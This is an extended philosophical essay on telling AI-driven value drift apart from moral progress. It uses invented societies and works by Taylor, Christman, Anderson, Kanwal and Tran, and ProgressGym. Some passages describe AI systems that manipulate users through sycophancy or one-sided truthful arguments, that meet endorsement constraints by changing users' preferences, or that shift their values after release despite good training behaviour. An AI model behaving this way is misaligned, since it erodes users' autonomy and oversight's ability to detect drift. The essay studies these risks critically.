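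People in Askham can give a similar account of surgery. They always wanted to survive operations, so if fewer patients die when surgeons ask for advice, that is a gain by their old standards too. That gain does not explain why anyone should be ashamed to marry without asking for advice. Taylor's condition can separate what a society learned from what it merely picked up, if it is applied to one part of a change at a time.

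A society whose values had drifted could still pass this test if its advisers could tell a convincing story about the change. Like Teng and colleagues' chatbot, a capable adviser could probably argue for a change in either direction. Most of Taylor's examples have a safeguard, because people who held the old view could recognise the problem the new view solves. Records from before the advisers arrived can show whether people recognised that problem.

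One form of Taylor's argument relies less on this safeguard. Pete, a teenager, resents his family because he half-consciously believes that the eldest child deserves more. Once he sees this belief clearly, he rejects it. Because he changed his mind by clearing up a confusion, he is confident that he has grown. Taylor considers this the most common form of practical reasoning. But if Pete's parents really had favoured his brother, and a social worker had talked him out of a justified complaint, Pete might feel just as confident that he had grown.

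Taylor claims only that a new outlook is better than the one it replaced. Even if Larkmoor and Askham had both improved on their own pasts, we would not know which had done better, or whether either had done better than it would have without AI.

### Learning where a value came from

John Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a value is not autonomous if the person would disown it on learning how they came to hold it. For example, a woman might disown her devotion to a revolutionary cause on learning that she holds it only because people kidnapped and tortured her years ago, and that she had suppressed the memory. A value can still be autonomous if the person disapproves of its history. A man may think his parents were too strict and still accept the person he became. To disown a value in Christman's sense, someone must feel alienated from it and want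 to be rid of it, as an unwilling addict does with a craving.

Christman's earlier version, from 1991, concerns the time when the desire was forming. Mele quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). The person must not have resisted the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also be minimally rational, not deceive herself, and be free of influences that inhibit self-reflection.

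The two versions can give different results for Askham. Suppose a woman of 65 married before the advisers came and now thinks it shameful to marry without asking them. The 1991 version depends on how she would have reacted in her late twenties if she had noticed the advisers teaching her this, and she might have been furious. The later version depends on what she would think today if the historian told her everything, and she might call it a lucky accident.

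Christman adds that a person's reflection must not result from distorting factors that guarantee its outcome. His examples include intimidation and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. Askham may fail this condition, since people there have to take their doubts about the rule to an adviser, while Larkmoor probably passes. But Askham would probably pass too if the adviser made agreement likely without guaranteeing it. Christman says the condition needs refining because everyone reflects in somewhat distorted ways.

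He also considers the objection that reflection can hide what a person really cares about. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. Influenced by his Christian upbringing, he tells himself he feels only a friend's concern for her. Someone who grew up with Askham's advisers might similarly explain away her wish to choose a husband alone.

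Even if people's values clearly passed this test, that would show only that the values are their own. A slaveholder on Merrow could learn exactly how he came to approve of slavery and still feel no alienation from that approval.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how people's preferences adjust to what is available, a process they seldom notice. Elster calls the resulting preferences adaptive. In the fable, the fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Similarly, a woman in Askham might stop wanting to choose her own husband because the shame of doing so would be unbearable, and sincerely believe that she never much wanted to.

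Elster distinguished adaptation from learning partly by asking whether the change reverses when the option returns. A fox that has tasted the grapes and found them sour will not want them even when they are within reach. Askham could let couples in one district marry without advice for a few years, with nobody thinking less of them. If many did so, their earlier reluctance was probably adaptive. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, because after forty years people may have permanently lost the wish to marry without advice.

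Larkmoor needs the same test. Some people there may say they never cared for bacon only because they can no longer afford it. A holiday in a country where they could afford it would be a fair way to test whether they still want it.

### Reasons, pressure and narrowed attention

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann asks what makes a change in someone's values legitimate. Roughly, she answers that the person must remain able to direct the change herself, and to notice and correct mistakes along the way. A man who takes a music class because he hopes to learn to love opera is trying to change his own values, and he can stop if he decides opera is not for him. Pressure, flattery and hiding the alternatives tend to bypass this ability.

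People can also lose it without anyone manipulating them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how putting a number on a value can draw attention away from whatever the number leaves out. Students who care about their grade average may gradually stop noticing whether they are curious. AI can make this worse. A company that screens job applications with AI will reject everyone who does not fit its stated criteria, whereas a human recruiter might meet an unusual candidate and realise that the criteria were wrong.

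If Askham's hospitals and courts publish the share of decisions that people make with advice, everyone will hear about mistakes made without advice, but few will notice what a person gains by working something out for herself. Larkmoor could have a similar problem if it measures kindness to hens in square metres per bird.

Ammann argues that blocking a legitimate change in people's values can also be a moral harm, so freezing their present values would not satisfy her. She draws on John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what is good and should protect their ability to change their minds.

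Her condition rules out much bad influence, but people can also drift through good reasons, as Chandra and colleagues showed with a truthful but selective chatbot. Suppose Askham's advisers never flattered or threatened anyone and gave only sound reasons, but gave reasons for taking advice three times as often as reasons for independence. Each person could defend each change of mind, and nobody could detect the imbalance from a single conversation.

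Meanwhile, some real improvements fail the condition, such as the abolition of slavery under British pressure.

### When an origin undermines a value

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave her the belief. One species does grow wild there, so her belief is true. But the pill would have given her the belief even if it were false, so she has no good reason to hold it until she checks a botany book.

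A debunking argument applies this reasoning to values. It needs a causal premise about what produced a value and an epistemic premise that this source does not track moral truth. The conclusion is that the value is unjustified, though it could still be correct.

The best-known argument of this kind is Sharon Street's 2006 "Darwinian dilemma" for moral realists. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and realists must say whether that influence had anything to do with moral truth. If it did not, our values would be right only by a remarkable coincidence. If it did, realists have to claim that our ancestors survived partly because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks biology has a better explanation. Parents who care about their children leave more descendants, whether or not caring for children is right.

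The historian's objection to Askham's rule, that it arose by accident, is also a debunking argument. No botany book can settle whether the rule is right, but surgical records could provide some independent support for part of it.

It is hard to know where to stop when criticising values for their causes. Every value has causes, and evolution also shaped the values people would have reached without AI. If natural selection undermines all of them, the historian has no values left with which to criticise Askham. Dale and Saad therefore distinguish global debunking arguments, which target every moral value, from local ones. Some local arguments favour Larkmoor, such as François Jaquet's argument that people's preference for their own species comes from tribal tendencies and is unjustified.

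Dale and Saad warn that an AI system trained to accept Jaquet's argument might then discard beliefs about the importance of friends and family, since these may have tribal roots too. They add that a system that first meets debunking arguments after its release could change its values then, even if it behaved well in training. Advisers could therefore start a drift by debunking their own values. They could also cause one in their users by explaining the embarrassing origins of some opinions and ignoring the origins of others.

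Constructivists do not entirely escape debunking. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop this belief after reflecting with full information, including how it evolved, then on a simple constructivist view it is mistaken by her own standards. Askham's rule would be mistaken in the same way if people there would abandon it on learning its history. If they would keep it, this argument gives constructivists no reason to object to it.

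### Other routes to the same values

In 1913, the physicist Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen ways to estimate how many molecules a given amount of a substance contains. The methods relied on different phenomena, such as the colour of the sky and the jiggling of particles in water, but gave similar answers. Their agreement helped convince doubters that atoms were real. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it.

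A value would be robust in this sense if people would have reached it with other advisers, or after hearing the arguments in another order. This condition is hard to meet, given how much path dependence the simulations of reflective equilibrium produced. But people could test it on a small scale. Larkmoor could give its students advisers from several developers, shuffle the arguments about farming, and see whether the students reached similar conclusions. Askham could do the same with the arguments for taking advice.

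Askham's rule looks fragile because an adviser without the accidental preference might never have taught it. Larkmoor's concern for animals might be less fragile if people were persuaded by seeing the inside of a farm, since they would have seen much the same thing whoever showed it to them.

Perrin's methods, however, were unlikely to share an error, whereas AI advisers are much more alike. They learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and their developers all want people to use them. If developers everywhere respond to users' liking for sycophantic AI, many different advisers could lead people to something like Askham's rule, and not by accident. The rule would then be robust because the advisers shared a bias, and its robustness would be no evidence that it is a good rule.

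A value can also be correct without being robust. If Merrow abolished slavery only because one adviser thought to read the slaves' words aloud, the islanders were still right to abolish it, even though they came to that decision by luck.

### A tie to what people first believed

Elgin's presumption in favour of "initially tenable" judgments, those people first found plausible, can serve as a sixth condition. There must be a reason for dropping any of these judgments, and the system as a whole must be at least as reasonable in light of them as any available rival. This gives earlier opinions some authority that later ones cannot simply override.

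Askham would need a better reason than one child's death to give up the view that competent adults may make their own mistakes. People in Larkmoor gave up the idea that farming needs no moral scrutiny, and they can explain why.

The obvious objection, as Merrow showed, is that the condition is conservative. Taylor discusses a version of this objection from John Stuart Mill, who thought that relying on moral intuitions would prevent people from improving everyday moral principles.

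Taylor answers that people are already committed to more than they have spelled out. Opponents of votes for women accepted that women were human beings with some claim to respect, so they had to explain why this did not entitle them to vote. They said that women were less capable, or that the order of things required different roles. Each excuse could be examined, and as these failed, the position became harder to defend. The advisers' questions put Merrow's slaveholders in a similar situation.

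This shows that people's views can change a great deal while staying connected to their earlier ones, so the connection is weak protection against drift. Over forty years, a patient adviser could find respectable reasons for someone to drop one old judgment after another. Taylor also accepts that argument may fail between people from very different cultures, because they might share too few commitments to begin.

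### Building endorsement into AI systems

Conditions like these could guide the design of AI systems as well as the study of their effects. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the fact that people's preferences change as they use AI. They allow a system to pursue a user's well-being only in ways that respect five constraints. The last column of the table gives ways a system could satisfy each constraint after joint drift.

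| Constraint | What the system must do | How joint drift could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | All of them have drifted together |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her satisfied, looking back, with how things went | She looks back with her new preferences |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to a baseline | The people who supply the baseline have drifted too |
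| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate | She has made no factual mistakes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when her preferences are unclear | Her preferences have become perfectly clear |

Kanwal and Tran write reflective endorsement as:

D(τ; θT) ≤ ε

Here τ is the history of the interaction, θT is the person's preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she is with the history, judged by those final preferences. The system passes if D is no greater than a tolerance, ε. It can pass by helping her in ways she will later appreciate, or by changing her until she appreciates whatever it did. Kanwal and Tran chose the final preferences for simplicity and mention that developers could instead look at endorsement over a longer period.

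Bounded influence does more to prevent this. At each step, it compares the preferences the person is expected to have when using the system with those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. One rule limits the gap at each step, and another limits the sum of the gaps over time.

Kanwal and Tran describe the single-step rule as a limit on how fast preferences can shift, but their formula limits the size of the gap from the baseline. This is better protection, because a system could obey a limit on speed and still move people far by moving them slowly. A system can break the rule about the sum even when a user's preferences have stopped changing. Suppose a user moves 0.1 away from the baseline in her first year and then stays there. Her gap adds 0.1 to the total every year, so if the total is capped at 2, the system breaks the rule in year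 21, although she has not changed since the first year.

The formula also compares expected preferences, which are averages, so it can miss influence that pushes in both directions. Chandra and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot, for example, supported whichever opinion a user voiced first. If an undecided user is equally likely to start on either side, her expected position stays in the middle, even though she almost certainly ends up at one extreme or the other. A developer could fix this by comparing the full distribution of outcomes.

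A better formula would still need a baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination or addiction. The advisers who helped free Merrow's slaves would have exceeded any strict limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran also concede that their framework cannot determine which changes are improvements without further moral commitments.

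### Asking people before and after

A change that produces its own approval is a problem for the other conditions too. The people who judge whether a step was a gain, an influence was distorting or an origin is embarrassing usually live after the change, and they may have acquired their standards along with their values.

One reply is to ask people separately at different stages. Suppose that forty years ago, before the first adviser was switched on, Askham's council had asked residents to write down what would count as having gone wrong. Someone might have written, "If people are ashamed to marry without asking, turn it off." The advisers could not have influenced that answer. Christman's 1991 test is similar because it concerns resistance while the desire was forming.

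But earlier people should not have a veto, because Merrow would then have kept its slaves. Kanwal and Tran describe a related problem with a rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues. Under that rule, a system's policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always passes, and in practice it would often be the only policy that does.

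It also matters which stages the historian compares. Askham's residents may have started by asking about surgery, then about marriage, and only later come to feel ashamed of not asking. People at each stage might have approved of the next small step, so she learns more by considering what people at the first stage would have thought of the last. If they would have been appalled, that is worth investigating, though she would find the same pattern on Merrow.

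Earlier people also need to understand the later values they are judging. Larkmoor's residents of forty years ago might have rejected their grandchildren's values at first, then changed their minds after a morning inside a farm. But whoever explains the later values can win approval by how they explain them, as the experiments with persuasive chatbots suggest. It would be fairer if someone also argued against those values.

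The most reassuring result would be that people with the old values came to see the point of the new ones once they knew the facts, and people with the new values could still explain the old ones well enough for their former holders to recognise them. This might happen in Larkmoor, because people there can remember why cheap eggs mattered. In Askham, the historian could show a young couple their grandparents' love letters and ask them why two people might once have wanted to decide on a marriage by themselves.

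## Conditions on what the values answer to

The young couple might find the letters moving and still marry only after taking advice. They would know a good deal about how Askham came by its rule, but a rule with a respectable history can still be bad. So they also need to ask what would show them today if the rule were a mistake. BonJour's answer for beliefs about the world was observation. Philosophers have suggested several things that could do a similar job for values, each at least partly outside the loop between people and their advisers.

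### Theories with support of their own

The independence constraint is Daniels's requirement that background theories have some support of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. She adopts a principle to that effect and defends it by arguing that people should not be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is really responsible for their choices because earlier causes determine them. These claims support her principle, but if she believes the one about responsibility only because of her original conviction, her argument adds nothing to that conviction. The argument would add support if she had come to believe the claim by studying the brain.

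Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, since anyone who invents theories to suit her judgments is not really using the method of reflective equilibrium. But honest people can break the constraint by accident, and AI makes this more likely.

A young man in Askham learned from his mother that deciding alone is shameful, and from an adviser that people who decide alone are overconfident. Both the rule and the theory rest on the same judgments, because the adviser learned its psychology from forty years of local writing by people who already disapproved of deciding alone and described anyone who did it as vain and hasty. He will not discover this overlap by examining his own reasons, because the judgments are other people's. He would have to trace the theory back to something like a count of how people's decisions turned out.

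The adviser could also teach him the theory from sound research and separately teach him to feel ashamed. Neither would depend on the other, so he would satisfy the constraint as Daniels stated it. But the theory and the shame would still fit together, because the same adviser supplied both. When AI is involved, the theory and the judgments therefore need separate origins as well as separate reasons.

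Larkmoor does fairly well here. Its main background theory is that hens feel pain, and if lame hens walk better after a painkiller, that is evidence for the theory whatever anyone thinks of farming. But some good values would fail. A free islander on Merrow might have believed, correctly, that slaves were as intelligent as their owners, but mainly because slavery seemed so clearly wrong to her. She would have been reusing a moral judgment to support a theory.

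### Living under the values

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people cannot learn enough about a moral rule without trying it. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that people often regret decisions they considered carefully. They have even less reason to trust their verdicts on imaginary cases, where nothing is at stake. Following John Dewey, she recommends experiments in living, in which people adopt a rule, see how it affects everyone who lives under it, and revise it if they cannot accept the results.

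She uses the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet as an example of what can go wrong without such experiments. He wanted women to have equal rights at once. But he expected that abolishing slavery immediately would wreck the economy and ruin slaveholders, so he proposed a plan under which most people being born into slavery at the time would wait decades for their freedom.

Experience tests values mainly through the expectations that go with them. Askham expects advice to prevent unhappy marriages. If couples who took advice are as unhappy as couples elsewhere, part of the case for the rule has failed. Larkmoor expects hens to live better on small farms, and would have to reconsider if half of them died of disease there. If a user and her assistant don't learn from experience in this way, they can settle on almost any values, as the two-equation model showed.

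But people interpret their experiences partly through the values those experiences are supposed to test. The slave trader John Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about his work, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously, so his own experience of the trade had not been enough to change his mind.

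A society can also produce experiences that seem to confirm its mistakes. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe societies that exclude women or people of colour from all but the most basic education. Members of these groups then have little chance to display their abilities, and everyone's daily experience appears to show that they have none. People in Askham have had so little practice at deciding alone that they are probably bad at it, and whenever one of them decides badly, the neighbours take this as proof that the rule is wise. Young people in Larkmoor may know intensive farms only from films that campaigners made to get the farms closed.

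Some experiences are harder to reinterpret than others. A family in Larkmoor that cannot afford enough food knows it is hungry, whatever the advisers say about hens, but a woman in Askham who feels stifled may decide that she is ungrateful.

Pleasant experiences can mislead people too. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people whose AI limits what they can do to one another, so that each can trust the others to cooperate. This encourages conditional cooperators, people who are willing to cooperate if others do. But it also gives selfish people a material advantage, and the share of conditional cooperators falls. If the population is mixed at the start, people eventually stop adopting the AI altogether. Early on, anyone judging by how well people treated each other would have seen cooperation improve, even though the preferences behind it were disappearing. Cooperation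 can last if people can refuse to deal with one another, though selfishness still wins in some of the model's outcomes.

### The people who bear the costs

The slaves' own experience mattered more than Newton's experience of the slave trade. Slaveholders in the American South wrote volumes claiming that slaves were content and better off than workers in the North, and Anderson thinks many of them believed it. She replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Slaves also broke tools, left plantations without a pass and wrote about what they had suffered. Anderson calls such resistance *contention*, and argues that without it powerful people can go on debating forever.

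She compares techniques for correcting the bias of powerful people to double-blind drug trials, which make wishful thinking less likely to affect the result but do not guarantee that it is true. The bias can be extreme. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from a French aristocrat to her daughter. After some tender passages, the aristocrat mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen other protesters. She calls the punishment of these people, who were her neighbours, a fine example.

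How much affected people's judgment proves depends partly on what morality is. Anderson thinks right principles are those that everyone could accept together, so mass refusal to live under a rule comes close to showing that the rule is wrong. A moral realist can treat the refusal as strong evidence and still think a whole population might reject a good rule.

Affected people also need a say in what replaces the old rule. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after slavery. According to *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014), freed people in each case contested the terms and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for.

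Philip Kitcher builds the same concern into his definition of moral progress. On his view, societies progress morally by overcoming the problems that beset them, as Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* explains. A resentful group can raise a problem, and people would decide what to do about it in an ideal conversation that represents everyone with a stake, uses the best available information, and requires each side to engage with the others. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of resolutions that such conversations endorse.

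One of Kitcher's commentators objected that much moral progress came from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, argues that neither account explains how people's fixed preferences change during a long conflict. The objection matters less if we use Kitcher's ideal conversation only as a standard, since he agrees that real change has been slower and less thorough than it could have been. The larger difficulty is that nobody can hold an ideal conversation, so somebody has to estimate how it would end, and in Askham people would ask an adviser to do that.

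*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the idea that using a good method might itself be a kind of moral progress, not just a means to it. If so, a society could improve in one respect by starting to hear complaints fairly, even before it changed any of its other values.

Askham could start by counting the people who leave. If couples keep moving to towns where nobody asks about their adviser, and hardly anyone moves the other way, that is evidence against the rule. It is the same kind of evidence as the escapes to the North, though much weaker, because people move for many reasons. Larkmoor has to consult both the poor families who are worse off under its new values and the hens that were worse off under the old ones. The families can speak for themselves, and although the hens can't, a farmer can open a gate between two pens and see where they go.

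A small number of complaints would not show that either society's values are good, because people who suffer under a value may share it. Kitcher calls this false consciousness, and wants societies to review some of their assumptions regularly even when nobody complains. Many complaints would not settle the question either. When Merrow abolished slavery, the former owners lost their wealth and resented it. Most people would say that losing power over others is a different kind of harm from being subject to it, but that is a moral judgment, and the owners would not have agreed.

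### Groups outside the loop

People who used little AI, or very different AI, can provide evidence that neighbours in Askham cannot. Suppose we are undecided whether people have good reasons for Askham's rule, which others could discover too, or whether the rule began by accident and the advisers merely repeated it. The table uses invented numbers to show what we should conclude when we learn that someone else holds the rule.

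| Who agrees | Chance of agreeing if there are good reasons | Chance of agreeing if it was an accident | Probability of good reasons, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour in Askham | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| A distant community without AI | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The neighbour would agree whether the rule had good reasons behind it or arose by accident, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. The distant community would be much less likely to agree if the rule had arisen by accident. If it disagrees, the probability that the rule has good reasons behind it falls to 31%.

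Such communities are already scarce, and those that avoid AI by choice are unusual in other ways. Researchers would therefore learn more by randomly choosing some towns to receive advisers later than others. Qiu and colleagues say that developers tend to treat people's preferences as an independent source of truth, even though the models have already influenced those preferences. Researchers would also have to avoid this mistake.

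Disagreement with outsiders does not prove drift. If a neighbouring island with no advisers still kept slaves, its people would disapprove of what Merrow had done. To learn more, some of Askham's residents could spend two years in a town without the rule while some of that town's residents live in Askham. If each group takes on the habits of its hosts, the exchange shows only that people adapt. If both groups end up preferring to decide for themselves, that is evidence against the rule that doesn't depend on what either town believed at the start.

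### Whether people could still change back

Even a society that has passed every test so far may have overlooked something, so it matters whether anyone could still find and correct the mistake.

Buchanan and Powell reach a similar view through a dilemma they take from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. We could measure progress by how close a society comes to an ideal. If the ideal resembles our own society, we can judge it fairly well, but it probably shares our blind spots. If it is very different, we know too little to say whether life there would be good. Gaus recommends modest improvements, which could leave the worst injustices untouched. Buchanan and Powell think this risk is smaller where other people take marginalised groups seriously and society tolerates bold "experiments of living".

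Larkmoor would pass if someone could argue for reopening the farms without losing her job, and if people she persuaded could vote to reopen them. Askham allows doubt in principle, but expects people to take their doubts to an adviser. A trial district where couples marry without advice would also count as an experiment of living. Reversing the rule everywhere would be harder, even if no law prevented it, because most adults have never made a big decision alone. Askham could keep reversal possible by teaching children to make such decisions themselves.

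Stability counts neither for nor against a value. In most places the rejection of slavery is stable and few people dispute it, and nobody should want more disagreement about it. A researcher who saw only that opinions had converged and stopped changing could not distinguish this consensus from lock-in. The condition is therefore about whether someone with a good reason to object could say so, and whether others would hear her and be able to act on it.

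A society also has to close off some options to protect people. Merrow, for example, should not keep a few slaves on one estate as an experiment in living. Deciding which options to close off again takes moral judgment.

### ProgressGym

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to study questions like these through measurement. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, and used it to train two language models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The models stand in for people of their time. To measure their values, the researchers asked each model 5,104 questions, such as whether a student who has missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy, and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers.

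Each step of the co-evolution task represents a century:

1. An AI system learns from the preferences of people in the current century.
2. A model representing the population trains on answers from the next century's model, which stands for the moral change that really happened.
3. The same model then trains on the AI's answers, which stand for the AI's influence.
4. The researchers compare the simulated population's values with those of the real centuries. Resemblance to later centuries counts for more.

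Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. The simpler one retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they stand. The other projects recent trends forward and trains the AI on the values people seem to be heading towards, so that the AI does not hold people back. The best score was 38.96 out of a possible 45, for an AI that looked two centuries ahead. The best score for the simpler approach was 38.65. Two other attempts to project trends damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and a gap of 0.31 is too small to show that either approach is better.

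The scores are also hard to interpret. They measure the similarity between lists of non-negative numbers, and quite different lists of this kind can score as similar. The researchers acknowledge that their historical models reflect changes in values only to a limited extent, perhaps partly because all started from Llama 3, a modern model. Nearly all the texts are in English. In the published pseudocode, the AI learns from each century's original model rather than from the population it has already influenced. If the program works the same way, it omits half of the feedback loop between the AI and the population.

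The choice of standard is a deeper problem. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but a score that rises with resemblance to later centuries measures progress only if later values are better. It also cannot measure progress beyond the present. A simulated population that adopted Larkmoor's concern for hens would not score higher for it, and might score lower for differing from the twenty-first century.

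Real history might also have gone differently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the British campaign against the slave trade to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. If those circumstances had been different, the standard we measure values against would be different.

Later work has mostly measured something narrower. Qiu and colleagues used loss of diversity as a sign of lock-in in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a year after ProgressGym. This avoids saying which values are better, but it would also treat a society's rightful agreement to end slavery as a sign of lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues measured how well people's values suited their environment, and warned that resisting some social processes may be a moral necessity.

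According to Minty (2026), in *Minty's Week in AI*, a *Nature* paper by Iason Gabriel, Julia Haas and William Isaac of Google DeepMind proposes testing whether an AI reaches acceptable moral conclusions for morally relevant reasons or only by imitation or luck. Testers could push back against its answers, or change the details of a case and see whether its verdict changes when it should. These tests would help Askham choose an AI adviser, but people would still have to decide which details ought to matter.

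### When the standards drift too

Suppose Askham holds a public inquiry into its rule, applies every condition in this section, and passes. The inquiry finds that psychological research supports the rule and that people who take advice report fewer regrets. Some residents complain, but the inquiry gives their complaints little weight, much as we might with drivers who object to speed limits. It discounts disagreement from outsiders because it considers them reckless. Anyone may argue against the rule, provided they take advice first.

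To apply the conditions, even honest members of the inquiry must rely on their existing values to decide what counts as a regret, whose complaints are reasonable and which outsiders are worth listening to. Standards of moral progress are also values, so they can drift along with the rest. If they do, a society can meet all of them and be no better than before. Larkmoor could hold a similar inquiry, with members who had learned from the advisers how much a hen's pain should count against the price of eggs.

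One reply is to fix the standards in advance, as medical researchers do when they state before a trial what result would count as success. Askham's residents could have done the same by writing warnings before the first adviser arrived.

But such standards also preserve the errors of the people who write them, and Merrow's free islanders would probably not have asked whether anyone should own slaves at all. Buchanan and Powell argue that any account of moral progress should be provisional, because people have often been badly wrong about morality and we have no reason to think the sources of their errors have gone. This holds even if there are permanent moral truths, since we may not know them all. It also holds if the right values are those that ideal reasoning would produce, because we never reason under ideal conditions.

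They add that a society may need to make some progress before it can judge progress well. Where women have never been able to study, people have poor evidence about whether women should have equal rights, and the evidence improves once some women can study. A society that fixes its standards at the start does so without that evidence.

A society could commit to procedures without deciding the results in advance. Askham, for example, might publish how many people move away, hold secret ballots on the rule, and hear from those it has shamed. This is better than a fixed list, but someone still has to choose the procedures. Merrow's council would not have given slaves a ballot, and nobody in Larkmoor forty years ago would have thought to ask what hens prefer.

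Askham could also combine the judgments of people at different stages. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. But if the stages disagree, Askham will use today's values to decide how much weight to give each.

No standpoint is neutral, but some standards are harder to shift than others. People in Askham would stop noticing hunger, or miscount how many of their neighbours had left, only after a great deal of drift. Much less drift would change their view of what makes a decision careless. A society worried about drift can rely more on the standards that are harder to shift, though many things that matter, such as dignity and independence, are hard to count.

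### The conditions side by side

The first eight rows of the table list conditions on how people reached their values, and the remaining rows list conditions on what the values answer to. A society can meet each condition even if its values have merely drifted, and can fail it despite having made real progress.

| Condition | What it can detect | How drift can pass | How progress can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
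| The change makes sense in only one direction | Changes that solved no problem people already had | Advisers tell a convincing story about the change | People cannot yet explain what was wrong with the old view |
| People accept the value after learning its origin | Values people would disown if they knew their history | People learn the history and no longer mind | Someone disowns a good value because its history upsets her |
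| People keep the value when a lost option returns | Values people adopted because they had no choice | They have permanently lost the old wish | People slip back into a bad habit |
| Reasons and not pressure caused the change | Flattery, threats and hidden alternatives | Advisers give sound but one-sided reasons | Foreign pressure ends slavery |
| The origin does not undermine the value | Values from a source unrelated to whether they are right | Advisers debunk only the rival values | An accident produces a good value |
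| Other routes lead to the same value | Dependence on one adviser or one order of arguments | All the advisers share a bias | Only one adviser thinks to let the slaves speak |
| People had reasons to drop earlier judgments | Judgments that disappeared without a reason | A patient adviser finds a reason for each | A good value has too little support in what people believed before |
| People at different stages approve | Large changes made in small steps | Advisers win over earlier people by how they explain the change | Earlier people are appalled by abolition |
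| Background theories have independent support | Theories that repeat the judgments they support | One adviser supplies both theory and judgments | A true theory rests partly on a moral conviction |
| Experience bears the value out | Failed predictions and unexpected suffering | People reinterpret the failures | A good change causes hardship |
| Those who bear the costs accept it | Harm that other people overlook | They blame themselves or cannot speak | Former slaveholders complain |
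| Groups outside the loop agree | Values that only the loop explains | The outsiders share the bias | The outsiders have not learned what insiders know |
| People can still object and change back | Silenced doubts and lost alternatives | People are free to object but no longer want to | People rightly rule out slavery for good |

Passing several conditions is better evidence than passing one, but only if the passes do not share a cause. If the same advisers taught Askham its psychology, helped people make sense of their regrets and summarised the complaints for the inquiry, their influence could explain all three passes. The historian would do better to start with evidence the advisers did not influence, such as letters people wrote before the advisers arrived and a list, compiled in another town, of who has moved there from Askham and why.
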